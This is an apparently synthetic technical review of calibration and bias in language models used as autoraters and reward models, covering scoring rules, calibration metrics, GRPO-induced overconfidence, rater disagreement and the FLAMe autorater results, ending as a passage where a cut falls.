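# Calibration and bias in language models trained to evaluate other models

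## What an autorater does, and what it means for its scores to be calibrated

An autorater is a language model that scores, classifies or compares the outputs of other language models, work that human raters used to do. Researchers also call it an LLM judge, an evaluator or an autograder. Its output can be a choice between two answers, a mark out of ten, a yes or no, or a probability. An autorater's probabilities are calibrated if, among the verdicts it gives with probability 0.8, about 80 per cent are right, and the same holds at every other probability it reports.

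### Why models do the rating

Chat assistants answer open questions, which have many good answers. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text, so they are of little use where no single reference exists. People can judge such answers, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and studied strong language models as substitutes. *Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) adds that human judgments are subjective and vary between raters. Expert ratings are even more expensive. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes them as costly and hard to scale, while a model produces ratings quickly and cheaply.

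Autorater scores have several uses. Public benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval compare chat models by an autorater's verdicts on their answers. A deployed system may generate several answers to one question, score them all and return the highest-scoring one (best-of-N sampling, or reranking). In training, the autorater's score for each of the model's responses serves as a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Safety evaluators use autoraters to flag harmful responses. An occasional wrong verdict on a benchmark shifts one model's average slightly, but a systematic error in a reward is more serious because training pushes the model towards whatever the autorater overrates.

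### A pairwise task and a pointwise task

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of an autorater's input and output. The input consists of an evaluation protocol (the kind of task and the criteria), the original question, and the response or responses to judge. The output is a written critique, which the developer can leave out, followed by a judgment.

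In pairwise evaluation, the autorater receives two responses and picks the better one. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A repeats itself about the money supply, while Assistant B explains possible effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. The autorater, OpenAI's GPT-4, receives both conversations and instructions to weigh helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities, disregard the order and length of the answers, and finish with a code for A, B or a tie. It rates A's answer as repetitive and short on clear examples, and B's as more helpful, relevant and detailed.

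In pointwise evaluation, the autorater receives only one response. In an example from Vu and colleagues, it is given a news article about a London council's plan to sell a Henry Moore sculpture, along with a one-sentence summary, and asked whether the article supports everything in the summary. The summary describes a woman sitting on a concrete plinth. The correct output is "No", with the explanation that the article does not mention the plinth. Vu and colleagues call yes-or-no questions "classification" and use "pointwise" only for ratings on a scale, such as coherence from 1 to 5, but in both cases the autorater judges a single response.

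In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Rating each answer on its own avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues warn that single ratings may not reflect small differences between two answers and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

None of these outputs contains a probability, so someone has to derive one. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, describe three ways to do it. The developer can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, run the same comparison many times and take the share of runs that favor B, or convert the model's internal scores for the words "A" and "B" into probabilities. These methods can give different numbers for the same pair, so anyone who claims that an autorater is calibrated has to name the method. A mark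 such as 8 out of 10 becomes a probability only after someone fits a function from marks to observed outcomes, which is one form of recalibration.

### Prompted models, trained autoraters and reward models

The simplest autorater is a general-purpose model given a prompt like those above, with no further training. A trained autorater is such a model trained further on examples of judgments. Foundational autoraters, such as those of Vu et al. and Xu et al., train on many evaluation tasks at once so that developers can prompt them for tasks that were not in the training data.

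Reward models come from a different tradition, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard construction: take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and train it on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that response 1 beats response 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

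P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Reward scores of 3 and 2 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 103 and 102. Interpreting rewards as a probability therefore requires a pair of them. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a reward model scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score wins. Vu and colleagues note that such a model also captures only overall preference. A developer can instead prompt an autorater to judge one aspect, such as safety.

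The boundary between LLM judges and reward models has since blurred. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts current systems into prompted LLM judges, scalar reward models of the kind just described, and generative reward models, which write reasons or criteria before they choose. A generative reward model is in practice a trained autorater whose verdicts serve as rewards. *J1* (2025) treats generative reward models and LLM judges as close in motivation, and the textbook uses the two terms interchangeably.

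### Agreement, ranking, calibration and bias

Developers who replace human raters with an autorater usually justify the change with a measure of agreement, such as the share of its verdicts that match human labels. Kim criticises this practice as ad hoc. Agreement is worth measuring, but an autorater that agrees with human raters can still fail in other ways.

Good ranking means that better responses get higher scores, or that correct verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking for confidence is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Best-of-N sampling needs only good ranking, because adding 5 to every score doesn't change which response is selected.

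Calibration concerns the actual values of the scores, which matter when a score triggers an action, such as when a rule accepts any answer scoring above 0.8 and sends the rest to a person. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, point out that an autorater can keep answers in the right order while its probabilities become unusable, since applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. They also stress that calibration holds only for a particular distribution of cases. An autorater that gives good probabilities on news summaries may not do so on computer code.

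An autorater is biased when something other than the quality it is meant to judge, such as the order or length of the responses, systematically affects its verdicts. A biased autorater can still be calibrated. For example, suppose an autorater always picks the longer response with a reported confidence of 0.65, on a set of pairs where the longer response is better 65 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated on that set, even though its verdicts depend only on length. An unbiased autorater can also be poorly calibrated, for example if its verdicts depend only on quality and are right 80 per cent of the time, but it always reports a confidence of 0.99.

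"Calibration" can also mean something else in this literature. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a calibration dataset is a set of responses that both people and the autorater have labelled. The analyst uses it to estimate how often the autorater recognises correct responses and how often it recognises incorrect ones, and then adjusts the overall accuracy figure for the model under test. This adjustment corrects the average but doesn't attach a probability to individual verdicts.

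### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure. The analyst sorts verdicts into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by its number of verdicts nₘ out of the total N:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |share rightₘ − average confidenceₘ|

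An autorater might give twenty verdicts, ten with a confidence of 0.9 and ten with a confidence of 0.6. If seven of the first ten are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. If six of the other ten are right, there is no gap. Each bin holds half the verdicts, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, each right verdict adds 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, so the first ten add up to 2.50. At 0.6 the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36, and the second ten add up to 2.40. The Brier score is 4.90/20, or 0.245. Lower is better, and the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. ECE lacks this property. The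 same twenty verdicts, with three different sets of reported confidences, make the difference visible:

| Confidence in the two groups | Verdicts right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 13 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 13 of 20 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 and 0.65 | 13 of 20 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |

Recalibration takes us from the first row to the second, removing the calibration error without changing agreement or ranking. In the third row, the autorater reports the overall accuracy every time, so its scores no longer distinguish the two groups. Its ECE is still zero, but its Brier score is slightly worse than in the second row.

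ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose that eight of the ten verdicts at 0.6 had been right instead of six. With two bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.20. With all twenty verdicts in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. Afrin and Shihab therefore rely mainly on the Brier score and a logarithmic counterpart, and use ECE as a secondary check.

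Calibration is easy to calculate, but few developers publish the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) blame convention in their position paper, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. The calculation needs only a confidence and a correctness judgment for each example, and they argue that most benchmarks already provide both. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a gap in method. Autoraters are one of their main concerns, because a miscalibrated autorater can distort the rankings and win rates that other researchers rely on.

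They make an exception for free-form writing, where neither "confidence" nor "correct" has a settled definition. This exception mostly doesn't apply to autoraters, because their verdict is usually a choice or a yes or no, even when they are judging an essay. But someone must still decide whether the verdict is correct, and people disagree about that on many tasks.

### The chance of being right and the share who agree

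A sum, or a claim about a source document, usually has a correct answer, so calibration has its ordinary meaning that the reported probability should match the chance that the verdict is correct. For a different kind of question, such as which of two poems is better, Li and colleagues set a different target, the preference distribution. For a given pair of responses, A and B, this is the share of a specified population of raters who would prefer each one. An autorater meets this target if it reports 0.6 for B when 60 per cent of those raters would prefer B.

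An autorater can match the split among human annotators perfectly and still be poorly calibrated against the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* with an ideal classifier that always reports the exact split. Suppose that annotators split 60 to 40 on every pair. The classifier's top choice always matches the majority's, so if the majority label is treated as the truth, the classifier has 100 per cent accuracy at a confidence of 0.6, and an ECE of 0.40. Recalibrating against those labels would raise every reported confidence to 1.0, and the scores would no longer reflect the 40 per cent of annotators who disagreed.

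Vote shares can be equally misleading about facts. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) considers many judges who answer one question independently and make random mistakes. If each is right with probability 0.6, the majority of 101 judges is right about 98 per cent of the time, although the winning share is only around 0.6. If the judges share a misconception, a large majority can be wrong. Vote shares therefore have to be checked against known answers to see whether they work as probabilities of correctness. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that, for them to do so, the leading option must be correct 60 per cent of the time among questions on which four options drew 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of the votes.

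Matching the split on each pair is also a stricter requirement than calibration. Suppose half of all pairs split 90 to 10 in favour of B and the other half split evenly. An autorater that reports 0.7 for B on every pair is calibrated to the verdict of a randomly chosen rater, because 70 per cent of verdicts favour B overall, but it misstates the split on every pair. Li and colleagues therefore measure distance from the split, calibration error and agreement with the majority separately.

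## What theory says a calibrated score can and cannot guarantee

### A verdict as a draw from a population

For a pair of responses A and B, let p be the share of the rater population that prefers B. Let Y be the verdict of a randomly chosen rater, with Y = 1 for B and Y = 0 for A. Then Y equals 1 with probability p. Li and colleagues build their method on this statistical model. Defining p as a share assumes each rater has a fixed opinion about each pair. If raters waver, p is the average of their individual probabilities of choosing B.

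Nobody observes p directly, but a developer with m verdicts on a pair can estimate it from the share that favour B. If the raters are independent draws from the population, this estimate is unbiased and has variance p(1 − p)/m. At p = 0.7, ten verdicts give a standard error of about 0.14, and a hundred give about 0.05. Few datasets have even ten verdicts per pair, so an autorater usually has to learn p from single verdicts, each 0 or 1, which proper scoring rules make possible.

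### Why the true share is the best report

Suppose the autorater reports r and pays the squared difference (r − Y)². With probability p the verdict is B and the cost is (1 − r)². Otherwise the cost is r². The expected cost is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on r, and it is zero when r = p. At p = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, and reporting 1 gives 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. The 0.21 comes from the raters' disagreement, so no report can avoid it. Using one random rater's verdict to forecast another's gives an average loss of 0.42, worse than either report, because two random raters disagree 42% of the time.

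Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a proper rule strictly proper if no other report does as well as the true one. Plenty of reasonable-looking rules fail this test. The absolute difference |r − Y| has expected value p + r(1 − 2p), a straight line in r, so whenever p is above one half the cheapest report is 1. For a pair on which 70 per cent of raters prefer B, the expected costs are:

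| Report | Squared difference | Logarithmic loss | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 2.07 | 0.30 |

The last logarithmic figure treats a report of 1.0 as 0.999. Without that limit the loss would be infinite.

Some scoring rules reward honest reports for a geometric reason. Subtracting the squared error from 1 gives a reward, 1 − (r − Y)². For a fixed report r, the expected reward is a straight line in p, 1 − r² + (2r − 1)p, which is tangent to the curve 1 − p + p² at p = r. The curve bends upwards, so each tangent lies below it except at the point of contact, and only the honest report, r = p, earns the highest expected reward. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under a mild regularity condition, every strictly proper rule has this form for some strictly convex curve. A developer can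 therefore choose among many such rules, which differ in how heavily they penalize particular mistakes.

### Two rewards that recover the share

Li and colleagues turn two of these rules into rewards for an autorater that writes its probability r as text. The Brier reward is 1 − (r − Y)², or 0 if the output contains no readable number. The logarithmic reward is log r when the verdict is B and log(1 − r) when it is A. Since log 0 is minus infinity, they clip r to between ε and 1 − ε, with ε = 0.001 in their experiments. An unreadable output receives log ε, the lowest possible reward.

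They prove that an autorater with the highest possible expected Brier reward reports exactly p on almost every pair. For a model whose reports vary from run to run, the expected reward on one pair is

s × [1 − (average report − p)² − variance of reports − p(1 − p)]

where s is the chance that the output is readable. The bracket is largest when the average report is p and the variance is zero. At that point it is at least 0.75, so the model also gains by always writing a readable number. For the logarithmic reward, the expected value p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r) is strictly concave in r, and its slope p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) is zero only at r = p.

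Clipping weakens the logarithmic result slightly. If 99.99 per cent of raters prefer B, every report from the clipping limit of 0.999 upwards earns the same reward, so the reward cannot recover shares beyond that limit. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to forecast events, likewise notes that a logarithmic score with a floor on the probabilities is not exactly proper.

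The proof holds only if the model can produce the right number for each pair and training finds the global optimum of the expected reward over the whole distribution of pairs and verdicts. The verdicts must also come from randomly chosen members of the target population. If the developer trains on majority labels instead, the same proof shows that the best report is 0 or 1.

### When the optimiser changes the target

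A proper reward does not guarantee that training reaches the reward's optimum. Li and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Standard GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this division can cause extreme overconfidence even with a proper reward. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes", and trained a minimal model to output that rate. With standard GRPO, the model output the lowest available probability, 0.01, for every category with a rate below one half and the highest, 0.99, for every category above it. Its ECE was 0.24, compared with under 0.01 without the division. Accuracy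 was 0.75 in both cases, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence.

The trouble is that the standard deviation depends on which verdict came in. For large groups, Ye and colleagues show that standard GRPO pushes reports towards a tilted target: it divides each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose p = 0.7 and the model's reports cluster tightly around 0.7. Under the Brier reward, a small change in the report changes the reward in proportion to 0.3 if the verdict is B and 0.7 if it is A. The weights become 0.7/0.3 for B and 0.3/0.7 for A, which makes the target 0.84. When the reports reach 0.84 the target has moved to 0.93, and it keeps moving towards 1. The logarithmic reward gives the same numbers. (This calculation assumes that the spread of rewards is still large compared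 with the small constant that GRPO adds to the denominator.)

Both papers recommend subtracting the average without dividing, which leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. So the proposition about the two rewards identifies the right target, but it cannot show that a particular trained autorater has reached that target.

### Calibration without information

A score can be calibrated without equaling p on every pair, as the earlier example of a constant 0.7 showed. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) gives an extreme case in which the true probability is 1 for half of a population and 0 for the other half, and a predictor that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated.

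The squared-cost formula shows what calibration leaves out. Let c(r) be the share of positive outcomes among all cases with report r. Applying the formula to each group of cases that share a report gives

expected squared cost = average of (r − c(r))² + average of c(r)(1 − c(r))

The first part measures miscalibration, and the second measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same score. A constant score of 0.5 gets 0 on the first part and 0.25 on the second, while the true probabilities get 0 on both. Gneiting and Raftery call the concentration of the forecasts sharpness, and they aim for the sharpest forecasts that remain calibrated. A weather forecast that repeats the historical average for the date is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness.

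Averages can also hide errors in a small group. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a medical predictor that is calibrated over all patients but miscalibrated for those with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the average much. Multicalibration, which the 2017 paper introduced, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. For an autorater, the groups could be coding questions, long answers or prompts in a particular language. The requirement covers only groups that the developer thought to include and has enough labels to check.

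### Majority labels make honest reports look wrong

An autorater that reports the exact split among raters looks miscalibrated against majority labels, as in the earlier 60–40 example. If 70 per cent of raters prefer B on every pair in a test set, an autorater that correctly reports 0.7 has an ECE of 0.30, while one that always reports 1.0 has an ECE of zero.

The Brier score has the same problem. Against majority labels, the honest report of 0.7 scores 0.09 and a report of 1.0 scores 0, where lower is better. The Brier score is still proper, but taking the majority turns an event of probability 0.7 into a certain one, so the best forecast is now 1.0. If the developer instead keeps one randomly chosen verdict per pair, about 70 per cent of the labels are B, and the ECE of the honest autorater approaches zero as the test set grows.

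Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proves that thresholding probabilities into 0s and 1s, as a majority vote does, leaves an error that no sample size removes. In a simulation, a model that matched the true probabilities exactly had an ECE of 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 cases. Single random labels don't have this problem, because ECE averages the labels in a bin before comparing them with the reports, and the noise cancels in large samples. Leznik is therefore mistaken to object to such labels on the ground that a report of 0.51 is about half a unit away from any 0 or 1.

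Baan and colleagues measured the effect on real disagreement. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items chosen because earlier annotators had been divided. On about 1,500 of these items, an oracle that reported the exact vote shares had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority label, while RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier, had 0.14. Temperature scaling, which recalibrates a model by dividing its internal scores by one fitted constant, lowered RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, far better than the oracle's. But RoBERTa's average distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and its predictions matched the vote shares nearly perfectly on fewer items than before.

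The two repairs measure different things. Leznik keeps the bins of ECE but replaces the share of positive labels in each bin with the average vote share. The honest report of 0.7 then has zero error, but so does a constant report of 0.7 on the earlier mixture of 90–10 and 50–50 pairs. Baan and colleagues instead measure the distance between the report and the vote share on each item, which for two options is |r − p|. By this measure, the constant report is off by 0.2 on every pair in that mixture. The measure needs many votes per item, which most datasets lack.

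Li and colleagues train towards the preference distribution, but they compute ECE and the Brier score against the majority label, leaving out ties. Their mean squared error against the vote share is the figure that matches their aim. With m votes on a pair, its expected value is (r − p)² + p(1 − p)/m, so even a perfect report (r = p) has an expected error of 0.021 on a 70–30 pair with ten votes.

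### Whose preference share it is

The share p is specific to a particular population of raters. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, writes p as a weighted sum of the individual raters' label distributions. Changing the weights changes p even if the prompt, the two responses and the raters' opinions stay the same.

Suppose 90 per cent of one group of raters and 40 per cent of another prefer response B. If the first group makes up 60 per cent of a population and the second 40 per cent, the share of the population that prefers B is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. If the groups instead make up 20 and 80 per cent, the share is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. An autorater trained on the first population predicts 0.70, so its expected squared error in the second is 0.04 higher than if it predicted 0.50. Its prediction is also 0.20 too low for the first group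 of raters and 0.30 too high for the second.

Recalibrating the score cannot fully undo such a change. If 70 per cent of each group prefers B on a second pair, both pairs have a share of 0.70 under the 60–40 mix and receive the same score. Under the 20–80 mix, the first pair's share falls to 0.50 while the second's stays at 0.70. Recalibration that uses only the score must still give both pairs the same value. If the pairs are equally common, the calibrated value is 0.60, which is wrong by 0.10 on each. Separating them requires information beyond the score, such as predictions for each group.

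*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the rater's identity "hidden context" when it affects the verdict but isn't part of the model's input. The paper gives the example of an imagined chatbot for college applicants, whose users are mostly from high-income families. When asked, most users say they would rather read other content than advice about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their verdicts makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little and hurts poorer students a lot.

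Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a result about Bradley–Terry reward models. With unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and no restriction on the scores, such a model ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the alternatives. This ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose three of five raters rank the responses B, A, C, and the other two rank them A, C, B. Then 60 per cent of the raters prefer B to A. But all of them prefer A to C, and only 60 per cent prefer B to C, so A has the higher Borda count and the higher reward. The model therefore gives B a probability below one half of beating A. Li and colleagues avoid this problem because their autorater predicts a separate probability for each pair.

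### Divided raters and an uninformed autorater

A score of 0.5 cannot show whether the raters are evenly divided or the autorater has too little information to predict their verdicts. More human verdicts would help only in the second case. Li and colleagues accept that their autorater's score is meant to describe disagreement among the raters. Expressing the autorater's uncertainty about p would require a distribution over its possible values.

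Asking for a confidence rating as well may not help. Lail gave OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and asked it to predict how 100 rolls would fall, with a confidence from 0 to 100. Its average confidence was 91 when the description contained no information about the weighting, and 15 when the description was nearly complete, even though its predictions were then almost exact.

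Lail instead estimates from existing labels how many human votes the autorater's prediction is worth, which was about five on ChaosNLI. If the autorater predicts 0.5 on a two-way question and seven of ten raters then choose B, the combined estimate is (2.5 + 7)/15, or 0.63. The larger the total, here 15 votes, the less another vote can change the estimate. Lail used this to choose which items to send to human raters. For the same number of labels, it removed 83 per cent more error than picking the items with the most uncertain predictions. However, picking the items with the fewest labels did about as well, so the ChaosNLI result is weak evidence that the method identifies where an autorater lacks information.

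### What a change of task leaves intact

Afrin and Shihab study what happens when a developer fits a recalibration function g on one task, the source, and uses it on another, the target. S is the autorater's reported probability that a single answer is correct, and Y is 1 if the answer is correct. Their theorems cover right-or-wrong answers, and Afrin and Shihab caution that pairwise preferences need their own calibration targets.

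Applying a strictly increasing function g to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged on any task, because AUROC depends only on which of two answers scores higher, and g preserves both the order and any ties. For example, cubing every score turns 0.9 into 0.73 and 0.6 into 0.22 but doesn't change AUROC. Temperature scaling is also strictly increasing, but isotonic regression fits a step function, which can merge different scores into a tie.

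Since ranking cannot reveal such damage, developers might use the accuracy gap, the difference between the two tasks in the share of answers that are correct, to put a lower bound on it. Calibration error is the average absolute gap between each score and the frequency of correct answers at that score. An average of absolute gaps is at least as large as the absolute value of the average gap, so the calibration error on the target is at least the absolute difference between the share correct and the average score. Suppose both are 0.80 on the source, while on the target the share correct is 0.60 and the average score is 0.75. The accuracy gap is 0.20, but the average score also fell by 0.05, so the calibration error is at least 0.15. If the average score had fallen to 0.60, the bound would be zero.

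A bound of zero does not show that scores remain calibrated on a new target. In Afrin and Shihab's example, half the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and on the source these scores match the true frequencies of correct answers. The first target is identical to the source. The second has the same mix of scores, but answers scoring 0.25 are correct 75 per cent of the time and answers scoring 0.75 are correct 25 per cent of the time. Half of all answers are correct on the source and on both targets, so the accuracy gap is zero for both targets, yet the calibration error is 0 on the first and 1/2 on the second.

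Sampling error makes the bound weaker still. Afrin and Shihab turn the bound into a test that can reject a recalibration function at a chosen confidence level but never approve one. With six candidate functions, 95 per cent confidence and 16 labelled cases per task, each estimated average has a margin of error of 0.44. The test subtracts six of these margins, 2.67 in total, from a gap that cannot exceed 1, so it never rejects a function. Reducing each margin to 0.05 requires 1,266 labelled cases per task.

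### Repair without labels, and when weighting works

A developer can have the autorater score any number of unlabelled target cases, but Afrin and Shihab show that these cases cannot guarantee a repair to its calibration. If every target case looks the same and has the same score, 25 per cent of the answers could be correct, or 75 per cent could be. The developer would see identical data either way and so would have to choose the same corrected probability q. Since 0.25 and 0.75 are 0.5 apart, q must be at least 0.25 away from one of them. The result holds when nothing restricts how correctness depends on the input and score in the target. To guarantee a repair, a developer needs target labels or a defensible assumption about what has stayed the same.

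Importance weighting rests on one such assumption, covariate shift, under which the mix of inputs changes but the chance that Y = 1 for any given input does not. Let w(x) be the frequency of input x in the target divided by its frequency in the source. The average target loss then equals the average source loss with each case weighted by w(x). This follows from writing the target average as a sum over inputs and replacing each target frequency with w(x) times the source frequency.

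For example, suppose a source contains 80 per cent news questions and 20 per cent coding questions, and a target contain equal numbers of each. The autorater gives every answer the same score, but 80 per cent of the news answers and 50 per cent of the coding answers are correct. The frequency of correct answers is therefore 0.74 in the source and 0.65 in the target. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for news and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for coding, so the weighted source frequency is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, which equals the target frequency.

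Besides a stable relation between input and correctness, the identity requires every kind of input in the target to occur in the source, because weighting can't make up for coding questions, for example, that the source lacks. The autorater's score must also be a fixed function of the full input, including any random seed, and the weights must be exact. In practice developers estimate the weights, so a failed correction doesn't show which condition was not met. Even with perfect weights, the method finds only the best function in the family being fitted, and that function may still be poorly calibrated. Afrin and Shihab then measured 1,176 transfers between real tasks, where these conditions are much harder to meet.

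*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* corrects a benchmark average by assuming that the autorater accepts correct answers at the same rate in the labelled set and the test set, and that its rate of accepting incorrect answers is also the same in both. If the test answers are longer and length affects the autorater's judgments, the corrected average will be wrong. The method also treats human judgment as the truth and assumes that any disagreement has been resolved beforehand.

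Weighting can correct for the change of raters described earlier if the developer recorded each rater's group and treats it as part of the input. When the mix changes from 60–40 to 20–80, verdicts from the first group get a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 and those from the second get 0.8/0.4 = 2. The weighted share is 0.6 × 1/3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.50, the correct value for the new population. This works only if opinions within each group are the same in both populations. If the verdicts are anonymous, the developer can weight only by the prompts and responses, which have not changed, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.70.

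## Experiments that train one autorater on many evaluation tasks

A proper loss moves an autorater's predictions towards the true share of raters who give each rating, but only on cases like those in its training data. Foundational autoraters are meant to also judge tasks that weren't in their training. This line of work starts with FLAMe, a family of autoraters that Vu and colleagues at Google published in July 2024.

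### How FLAMe learns from 102 tasks

The idea comes from instruction tuning, in which a model trains on many kinds of instruction and gets better at following new ones. Vu and colleagues gathered 5.3 million human judgments from public datasets and divided them into 102 tasks. A task is one kind of judgment on one dataset, so a dataset can supply several. In HelpSteer, for example, people rated each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Pairwise choices and ratings on a scale make up more than half of the collection. Vu and colleagues left out labels written by models such as GPT-4, because such labels can be wrong and some companies forbid customers from using them to train competing models.

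Every example has the same three parts: instructions, context and evaluation. In the earlier example about the Henry Moore sculpture, the instructions explain what it means for an article to support a summary, the context contains the article and the summary, and the evaluation contains the answer "No" and the reason. Vu and colleagues took three to four hours to convert a dataset to this layout, and sometimes had to ask its creators what they meant. Because the instructions are ordinary text, a developer can describe a new task in the same way.

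Training started from PaLM-2-24B, a Google model with 24 billion parameters that already followed instructions. The model learned to predict the evaluation text from everything before it. It trained for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, a total of 960,000 examples, which is less than a fifth of the collection. Tasks appeared in proportion to their size, capped at 65,536 (2^16) examples. With this cap, a task with a million examples would appear about 6.6 times as often as one with 10,000, instead of 100 times as often.

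### Results on tasks outside the training data

Vu and colleagues compared three versions of FLAMe with six prompted models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on twelve benchmarks. One benchmark, HelpSteer, was part of FLAMe's training data, and the other eleven were held out. The table shows the percentage scores, with the best of the six prompted models in the last column.

| Benchmark | PaLM-2-24B before training | FLAMe | FLAMe-RM | FLAMe-Opt-RM | Best prompted model |
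|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (chat, reasoning, safety) | 62.9 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |
| LLM-AggreFact (support in a source) | 54.8 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| SummFeedback (summaries) | 13.3 | 48.0 | 53.1 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaFarm (instructions) | 52.3 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
| RankGen (continuations) | 58.2 | 62.1 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 66.0 |
| CoPoet (poems) | 54.2 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 52.9 | 56.9 |
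| ContrSearch (continuations) | 46.0 | 69.9 | 57.5 | 48.7 | 57.5 |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 85.5 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 94.6 |
| Dipper (paraphrases) | 48.3 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 48.3 | 50.6 |
| LitTrans (literary translation) | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 72.7 |
| LFQAEval (long answers) | 70.3 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 69.5 | 77.0 |
| HelpSteer (ratings, in training data) | 20.0 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 35.9 | 41.3 |

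Training clearly improved PaLM-2-24B. It gained 23 points on RewardBench and 26 on LLM-AggreFact, though nothing on paraphrases or poems.

The comparison with prompted models is less clear-cut. Vu and colleagues count eight wins in twelve, but they credit FLAMe with a win whenever any of its three versions comes first. The plain version beats all six prompted models on five benchmarks, and FLAMe-RM beats them on six. Except on RewardBench, they drew at most 256 examples per task, which gives a score near 50 per cent a standard error of about three points. FLAMe's twelve-point lead on ContrSearch is much larger than that, but FLAMe-RM's 0.6-point lead on CoPoet could easily be chance. SummFeedback was also only partly new to FLAMe, whose training data included pairwise choices from the same dataset. Google's own Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not among the six, scored 88.1 on the public RewardBench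 leaderboard, slightly above FLAMe-RM.

FLAMe was also useful for choosing between answers. CodeGen-16B, a small code-writing model, solved 21.2 per cent of a set of Python problems with a single attempt. When FLAMe compared ten attempts and chose one, the figure rose to 31.1 per cent, while a perfect chooser would have reached 46.9 per cent.

### Fifty more steps, and a mixture tuned on the test

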